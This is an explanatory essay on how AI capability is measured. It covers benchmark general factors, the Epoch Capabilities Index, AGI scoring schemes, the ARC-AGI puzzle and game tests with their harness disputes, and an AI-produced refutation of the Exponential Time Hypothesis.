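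### Do language models have a general factor?

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in 591 language models, which they selected from nearly 4,000 in a public collection by discarding near-copies. They used 12 tests made from benchmark questions on subjects such as law, medicine, history, school mathematics and common sense. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, well above the figure for people.

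Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, and language models don't get tired or nervous, so their scores contain less random error than people's. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and a set of similar tests tends to produce a stronger factor. But even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. On this sort of material, language models seem to have more uniform abilities than people.

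Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower abilities that psychologists recognise in people: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. A model with these four abilities failed because it gave some quantities a negative variance, which is impossible. A model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted acceptably. They named the general factor "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

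The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a range of tests broad enough for people, and AI systems may need a different range. So a general factor depends on the tests as well as on the systems tested.

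### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Comparing models is hard because companies test them on different benchmarks, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round this. The paper comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is high if all its questions are about equally hard. The formula predicts

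score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score 93%, and GPT-4o, with 1.77, should score 28%. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

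Ho and colleagues write that capability is "of course" not a single number, but that they assumed it was for simplicity. The assumption worked surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted on average for 81% of the variation. The capability number also predicted a measure outside the 38 benchmarks, the evaluation group METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take people. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

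Some of the errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while several of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The scale also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark in two would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined what a single scale leaves out. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation. He could pick out only one other pattern in the rest, and its statistical significance was borderline. Models ranked high on it if they were good at operating computers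 and finishing office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all Claudes and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham had filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

### Ability or money?

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In what he calls the deep world, models have a single underlying ability, and a company that improves it makes its models better at everything. In the contingent world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay to improve each ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

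Spending could easily produce a factor as strong as the one Ilić and Gignac found. Suppose a company's budget correlated at 0.85 with its models' scores on every benchmark, and nothing else connected the scores. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, almost exactly the average Ilić and Gignac found. Release date could have the same effect. Among children aged three to ten, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, but Burnham's analysis combines models from different years.

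Ilić and Gignac compared the general factor with the number of parameters in each model, the values that training adjusts. The correlation was 0.54, so size is associated with about 29% of the variation in the general factor, and extra parameters helped less and less as models grew. Larger models cost more to train, but the number of parameters is only a crude measure of the money spent, so both explanations remain possible.

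Burnham took "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Companies were also paying heavily for specialised training material. They would hardly need it if one ability governed everything, although training on it might also help with other tasks. He thought a better test would be an unusual benchmark unlike anything in the training.

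Results in robot control suggest that a good deal of ability carries over from one field to another. On RoboDojo, which tests how well a model can control a simulated robot with two arms, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model, although only Anthropic knows everything that the training contained.

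The answer affects how much we can trust a single number. In the deep world, a model with a high score should also do well at tasks that no benchmark covers, whereas in the contingent world it will do well only at tasks that somebody has paid to make it good at.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps an updated version of the capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

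In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable soon afterwards. The first GPT-4 scored 126, and GPT-5 was about halfway between it and Fable.

The index is most useful for showing trends. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models of the older type improved by about 6 points a year. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI projected a best score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% chance that the next record-setting model would score between 164.5 and 174. Fable's score was at the upper edge of that range.

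A score means little until somebody connects it to actual tasks. Epoch AI records that one version of GPT-5 mini, with an index score of 142, got 78% on a practice paper for a hard American school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. When the index began, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable would correspond to a time horizon about 28 times as long (2 to the power of 24/5), but the relation may have changed since.

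Small differences in score mean even less. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, but each score could be off by about three points either way, so their order could easily be due to chance. A record on the index also doesn't make a model best at everything. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

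Another index can put the same models in a different order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that in July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5 by 61 to 60, while Epoch AI had Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 159. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis then revised its own index twice within about a week in September. Under the old version, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. The company removed a benchmark that had become too easy and added new tests, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. After it added two more benchmarks, the models tied at 53, though neither model had changed. The article adds that Fable was still better at knowledge work and scientific computing and Astra at software work and automating workflows, differences that the tied scores did not show.

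### A score out of 100 for general intelligence

The indices compare models only with one another, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them with people. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its co-authors include the AI critic Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analyses. It has the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The group chose ten broad domains and gave each 10 points. A system earns all 10 by matching a well-educated adult in that domain. The last column shows different weights, which Reynolds offers as an example.

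| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Weight in Reynolds' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8 |
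| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 100 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, more than half of them in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in storing long-term memories, the ability to learn something new and still remember it in a later session. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so GPT-5's 57% does not represent the current state of AI.

The score also does not reflect some of the progress since then. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so GPT-6 Astra, which later solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, could not score higher. A system far better than any person in nine domains but with no long-term memory would get 90%, and so would a system slightly worse than an educated adult at everything, though the difference would matter to most employers.

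Hendrycks and colleagues set the limit because they want to know whether a system has the whole range of an educated adult's abilities. Without it, enormous skill in mathematics could make up for having no memory. They state that current systems are far smarter than people on some specific tasks, but the total doesn't include this advantage.

### Other ways to add up the domains

Within the limit, strengths still make up for weaknesses, because the total is an ordinary average. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fourati objects that a system that fails completely at memory or perception isn't general, whatever its average.

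One stricter method is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's scores, as fractions of the human level, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Because one score is zero, GPT-5 gets 0%. GPT-4 also gets 0%, so the measure shows no progress between them. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of the human level, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%.

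Fourati avoids exact zeros by replacing them with a millionth, and gets 16% for GPT-5. But with the scores in the table, a millionth gives 15% and a hundredth gives 39%. Nobody has a good reason to prefer either replacement, and the choice changes the result more than most real improvements would.

His own proposal uses a whole family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the domain scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores drag the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. In support, he points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the puzzle tests that Chollet began. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves has no reason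 to equal its percentage of general intelligence.

Human cases raise a stronger objection to using a geometric mean. A deaf professor would score at or near zero on auditory processing, and a score of zero would put her general intelligence at zero too. Henry Molaison lost nearly all ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. Lacking one ability can be a serious handicap for some purposes without eliminating a person's other abilities.

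Reynolds keeps the ordinary average and changes the weights. He gives more weight to abilities that have high loadings on the general factor in people, and takes into account which abilities others depend on. His example weights raise GPT-4 from 27% to about 30% and GPT-5 from 57% to about 64%. Oddly, they make memory storage count for less than before, though he complains that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence. He calls the weights illustrative and open to revision. Loadings in people may also be the wrong source of weights for machines, whose abilities need not depend on one another in the same way.

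His argument against testing only once is better. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the 70% is misleading. He recommends repeating the tests after a delay, without giving the model the earlier conversation, and checking whether it remembers what it was taught.

### When one number is enough

How much a weakness matters depends on the work. An assistant dealing with the same clients for months needs long-term memory, but a system that translates stand-alone letters hardly does. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the abilities separate until they know the job. They estimated how well six AI systems did on 18 abilities and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each ability mattered in their work.

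They compare this with the high jump. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear bars up to two metres can predict how she will do at any height. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps is of little use unless the coach also knows how high the bars were. An average over benchmarks is like the 85%. The Epoch index is closer to the two metres because it accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, but it treats the benchmarks as if they all measured the same ability.

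Using one number does little harm when comparing language models. Prunty and colleagues found that the six systems' scores varied more from one ability to another than from one family of models to another. If the models have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, one number can rank them quite well. Large differences on the index, such as the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, are meaningful, but differences of a point or two are not. A buyer with one task in mind should look at scores for that task.

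A person's scores would not fit on the same scale. People did far better than GPT-6 Astra on the everyday scenes of Humanity's Sixth Sense, so the formula would have to give them a higher capability, C, than Astra. But almost nobody could answer a single question on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which would require a far lower C. No value of C fits both results, so an index can rank Astra among language models but cannot show whether Astra is more or less intelligent than the people who use it.

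## Do tests that people pass and machines fail show a lasting gap?

People still understand everyday scenes far better than GPT-6 Astra does, but that doesn't show whether the gap will last. The best evidence on this question is the record of the ARC-AGI tests. François Chollet began them in 2019, and ARC Prize, a foundation he set up with Mike Knoop, now runs them. The foundation looks for tasks that untrained people can do and the best AI systems can't. Machines have caught up on each version so far, and ARC Prize is preparing a fourth.

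### Puzzles with a hidden rule

In ARC-AGI-1, the original version, the solver has to find the rule that links pairs of coloured grids. In an invented example, the first grid of a pair contains a hollow square, and the second contains the same square with a red middle. The solver then gets a new grid with three hollow squares of different sizes and has to draw the second grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

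Computers were bad at these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first did poorly however much text they were trained on, and still did in March 2026. Reasoning models did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the testers' spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

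ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24%. By late December, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Austrian group Fields Model, had won its 2026 contest with 91.25%. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, which nobody had done before.

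Some of this progress may come from practice. A company can have its model invent new puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms. After millions of repetitions, little in the real test is new to the model. ARC Prize believes that companies have done something like this, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and never mentioned colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC in training, so its score partly reflected crystallized skill.

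### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games designed to resemble existing games as little as possible. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, cd82, the player has to work out that one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

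A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. A system that beats the median can earn up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game.

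Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that matches people on three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

The final score is the average over all the games.

Because of the squaring, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. A system that finished every level with five times as many actions as people would score 4%. Halving its number of actions would raise its score to 16%, and halving it again would raise its score to 64%.

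### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tried each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco and kept it only if at least two finished it. Individuals do much worse, succeeding in 145 of the 342 attempts that the article lists for the 25 public games, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The public games are also easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

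The March 2026 comparison of 100% for people with less than 1% for machines was therefore partly a comparison of a group with an individual. The gap was still large, since a typical person could finish about four in ten of the public games and the models hardly any. The baseline for the number of actions also leaves out everyone who failed a level, so a system that matches it does as well as a typical successful player.

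The choice of games matters too. ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on people, and the finished test has 135. A test that includes only what people can do may show that machines lack some human abilities, but not what share of all abilities they lack. A test built in the same way around what machines can do could include multiplying a thousand pairs of ten-digit numbers in a second, which no person could do.

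### How the early models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next generation of models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of those models' play to find out why.

The models often noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined them into a plan for copying the pattern.

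The models also mistook the games for ones described in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout, and wasted actions testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball. One would expect this of a system with vast crystallized knowledge and little fluid intelligence.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of one game in 37 actions, although it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines, and the model kept its mistaken theory and never recovered.

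The two models scored almost the same but had opposite weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too early. GPT-5.5 sometimes stated the right idea but kept proposing others instead of acting on it.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in about eight months. The dates and most of the highest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last three scores for the standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare all models in the same way.

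| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

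Few people foresaw how fast this would happen, but in July The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores might come to matter little once models had better memory or understood unfamiliar games better, both of which soon happened.

Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, it translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra went further in the same direction. As it played, it kept notes in its own shorthand on where each object was, which cell to click for each effect, and which changes to make in which order. In one game it noted the length of every moving part and then planned a sequence of extensions and retractions. Its predecessors had noticed single effects, but Astra combined them into a set of rules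 it could plan from.

With OpenAI's harness, Astra beat the median successful person on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a machine would need far more exploration even in games it could eventually win. That is still true of programs that search by brute force, but the best language models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

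This is evidence against the view that people differ from machines in their ability to learn from little experience, at least in games this small. Chollet's definition of intelligence counts experience and not computing power, so Astra did better than the people on his measure. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game. The foundation also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in one game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

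### How much credit belongs to the harness?

The standard harness gives the model the current state of the game and any notes it saved, but discards the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. OpenAI's harness keeps that reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these two features, against 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that testers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

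*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software, which clearly matters a great deal, but so does the model. Astra reached 99.9% only with the two software features, but the same features took GPT-5.6 Sol to just 38.3%. Without them, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same treatment. For comparing a model with people, OpenAI's harness seems fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. Letting the model write and run programs would make that comparison less fair, because the players had no computer to help them. Astra did this in a separate experiment and built tools such as a maze solver. ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the joint performance of the model and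 its tools.

Evidence also supports Chollet's objection to purpose-built software. Researchers at Duke University wrote such software, called a harness, after studying three of the games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% score came partly from the researchers' own intelligence.

### Easy questions and paid work

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than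 with text.

A small error rate is enough to produce a drop of this size. A system with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will be right five times in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). It would complete a job with 100 such steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a careful worker catches and corrects some of them, but the example shows how a system can pass an exam and still be unreliable. People make slips too, so the size of the gap depends on how consistent they would be on the same questions.

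The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Clients wanted the work in the index done, so it is not a test of tricks that machines happen to miss. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, yet the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. Astra had nearly finished the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and still fell short on about four projects in five. So a machine can pass a test that people pass easily and still be unable to do other things people can do. But "people" here again means the right person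 for each job, since few individuals could do all the projects to a professional standard.

### Have people moved the goalposts?

When a machine passes a test, someone usually says that the test never measured intelligence, and someone else complains that people are changing the standard. ARC Prize looks like an obvious target for that complaint, because it used the failures of early 2026 as evidence that AGI had not arrived and now says that Astra's success doesn't show that it has.

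This is consistent because a test can check for one ability that general intelligence requires without checking for all of them, just as an eye test checks for only one of the abilities that driving requires. ARC Prize also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target". Changing a standard after machines meet it is less suspicious when the change was promised in advance.

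The complaint is fair against people who treat every failure as important evidence and every success as none. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a lasting gap exists. She expects machines eventually to pass any given test with a probability of 50% if there is such a gap and 90% if there isn't (the numbers are invented). After one pass, the probability of a lasting gap should fall to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 36%

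and after three independent passes to about 15%. She could refuse to change her mind by saying that machines would have passed just as easily with the gap as without it. But then their earlier failures were no evidence of a lasting gap either.

### What each interpretation predicts

If the gap was only one of degree, models should pass any fixed test as they improve, and they should pass later tests sooner because they start closer to passing. The record fits this fairly well. Models took about five years to pass ARC-AGI-1, little more than one year to pass ARC-AGI-2 and about six months to pass ARC-AGI-3, and their scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising quickly.

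A difference in degree doesn't explain why the gap between people and machines on ARC-AGI-1 lasted so long. Training models on more text did not close the gap, which began to close only when engineers built reasoning models. Plain text predictors therefore seem to have differed from people in kind, but only until engineers changed the design. Anyone who argues for a permanent difference needs to explain why no redesign could remove it.

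The tests may have missed what matters. If so, narrow systems should be able to pass them, and systems that pass should not be much better at other tasks. The grid puzzles provide some evidence for this. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, and few people would call such a small program generally intelligent. The evidence from the games is mixed. In the ARC-AGI-3 track of the contest that closed in 2026, the best entry scored 72.56% without internet access, but its makers had built it for that purpose. Astra, on the other hand, is a general-purpose model, and such models became much better at freelance work in the same period that they learned to play the games. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, which would weaken this point, and outsiders can't easily check.

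Or perhaps each new test reveals a real weakness that the last one did not. If so, the weaknesses should be specific enough to fix, and the fixes should help with other work. New weaknesses should still appear, but they should be narrower and harder to find. This seems to best explain the results from 2026. The early models couldn't turn observations into a theory and keep hold of it, which would have hampered them in any long task. By November, Kelly's team had to collect questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and the best models still answered nearly all of them correctly. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception. This interpretation doesn't imply that people will always be better than machines at something, because test designers might one day run out of weaknesses to find.

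ARC-AGI-4 should help to separate these possibilities. ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and, as Faisal reports, is aiming it at the "invention gap", tasks that require creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. If machines differ from people only in degree, scores should start low and climb within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, without any change in how engineers build the models. If the test doesn't measure what it is meant to, systems built specially for it should do well while ordinary models become no more inventive elsewhere. If it exposes a real weakness, scores should stall until engineers find out what is missing, and the models should then improve at other inventive work too. The strongest evidence for a lasting gap would be scores that stay near zero through several redesigns while the same models go on improving at everything else, which has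 not happened on any of the three ARC-AGI tests so far.

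## Have AI systems had new ideas?

The people who design ARC puzzles know the answers, but a system that solves an open problem in mathematics has done something no person had managed. In 2026 AI systems solved several hundred open problems, including some of the most famous. To judge whether the systems had new ideas, we need to know who chose each problem, which parts of the solution mathematicians already had, what the system added and how much people helped.

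People can easily mistake finding an existing solution for having a new idea. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. That was useful, but it was gathering information. At the time, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI was most immediately useful for tasks like searching the literature, not for solving the hardest open problems.

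### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis said

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a row of on/off switches can be set so that every rule in a list is obeyed. Each rule mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off ...". With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

Better methods than trying every setting have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives their hypothesis as the claim that for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time

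2^(cn)

If c were 0.1, adding ten switches would double the time, no matter how large the puzzle already was. To refute the hypothesis, someone had to find an algorithm for which the number of extra switches needed to double the time grows without limit as the puzzle gets larger.

Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too, by showing that a fast method for one of them would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Ryan Williams of MIT was one of the few researchers who publicly doubted it.

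On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. Because √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n.

### A dial that takes the puzzle apart

The OpenAI paper contains two methods. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one that takes up most of the paper. This method counts the settings that obey every rule, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. A setting scores 1 for each rule it obeys and 0 for each rule it breaks. Multiplying a setting's scores gives 1 if it obeys every rule and 0 otherwise, so adding these products over all settings gives the count.

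Counting the good settings is much easier when the puzzle splits into independent parts. If 60 switches fall into three groups of 20, and no rule involves switches from more than one group, one can count each group's good settings separately and multiply the results. That means trying 3 × 2²⁰ settings, about 3 million, instead of 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion. The rules of a hard puzzle connect all the switches, so it does not split this way.

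The algorithm gets around this by embedding the puzzle in a family of related puzzles, one for each value of T. The original puzzle is the one at T = 0. As T changes, some rules depend on a blend of two switches instead of one. At a few values of T, the blends remove enough of the links between teams to make counting feasible.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with a puzzle of only three switches. Its first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and its second rule requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Both rules mention switch 2, so the puzzle does not split, and five of the eight settings obey both. Now let the second rule read the following blend wherever it used to read switch 2:

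(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3

If switch 3 is on, the second rule scores 1 at every position of the dial, and three of the four settings of the other two switches obey the first rule. If switch 3 is off, only the two settings with switch 2 on contribute anything, and each contributes 1 − T. The total is therefore

3 + 2 × (1 − T) = 5 − 2T

At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total follows a straight line, the algorithm can use its height of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 to find its height at T = 0, which is 5, the answer to the puzzle that doesn't split.

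In large puzzles, no single position of the dial can cut every link, so some rules depend on a summary of another team's switches, such as how many of them are on. In the example with 60 switches, each team's summary would have 21 possible values, from 0 to 20. The algorithm would have to go through all 21³ = 9,261 combinations and count the three teams afresh for each one. That comes to about 29 billion settings, still far fewer than the roughly billion billion settings of all 60 switches together.

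The total also follows a curve more complicated than a straight line, so the algorithm needs its height at several positions, along with its slope and higher rates of change. These rates take a lot of work to compute because the slope depends on the links that the dial has just cut. Using smaller teams requires more summaries, and using fewer positions requires more rates of change. The hardest part of the proof is a construction that keeps all of this work small at once.

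### What was old and what was new

Much of this has a long history. Dias and Lima trace counting with polynomials to Leslie Valiant's work on a quantity called the permanent, and mathematicians have long known how to reconstruct a curve from its heights and slopes. The step that thins out the rules of a crowded puzzle came from Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane, two of whom were among those who proposed the hypothesis it helped refute.

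The new part seems to be the dial and the construction that keeps the costs down. Like the step that solves the mutilated chessboard, they describe the problem in a new way that makes it easy to see or calculate what the old description hid. The original puzzle contains no blends and no dial, so there is a good case for calling the algorithm a creative solution by McCarthy's definition.

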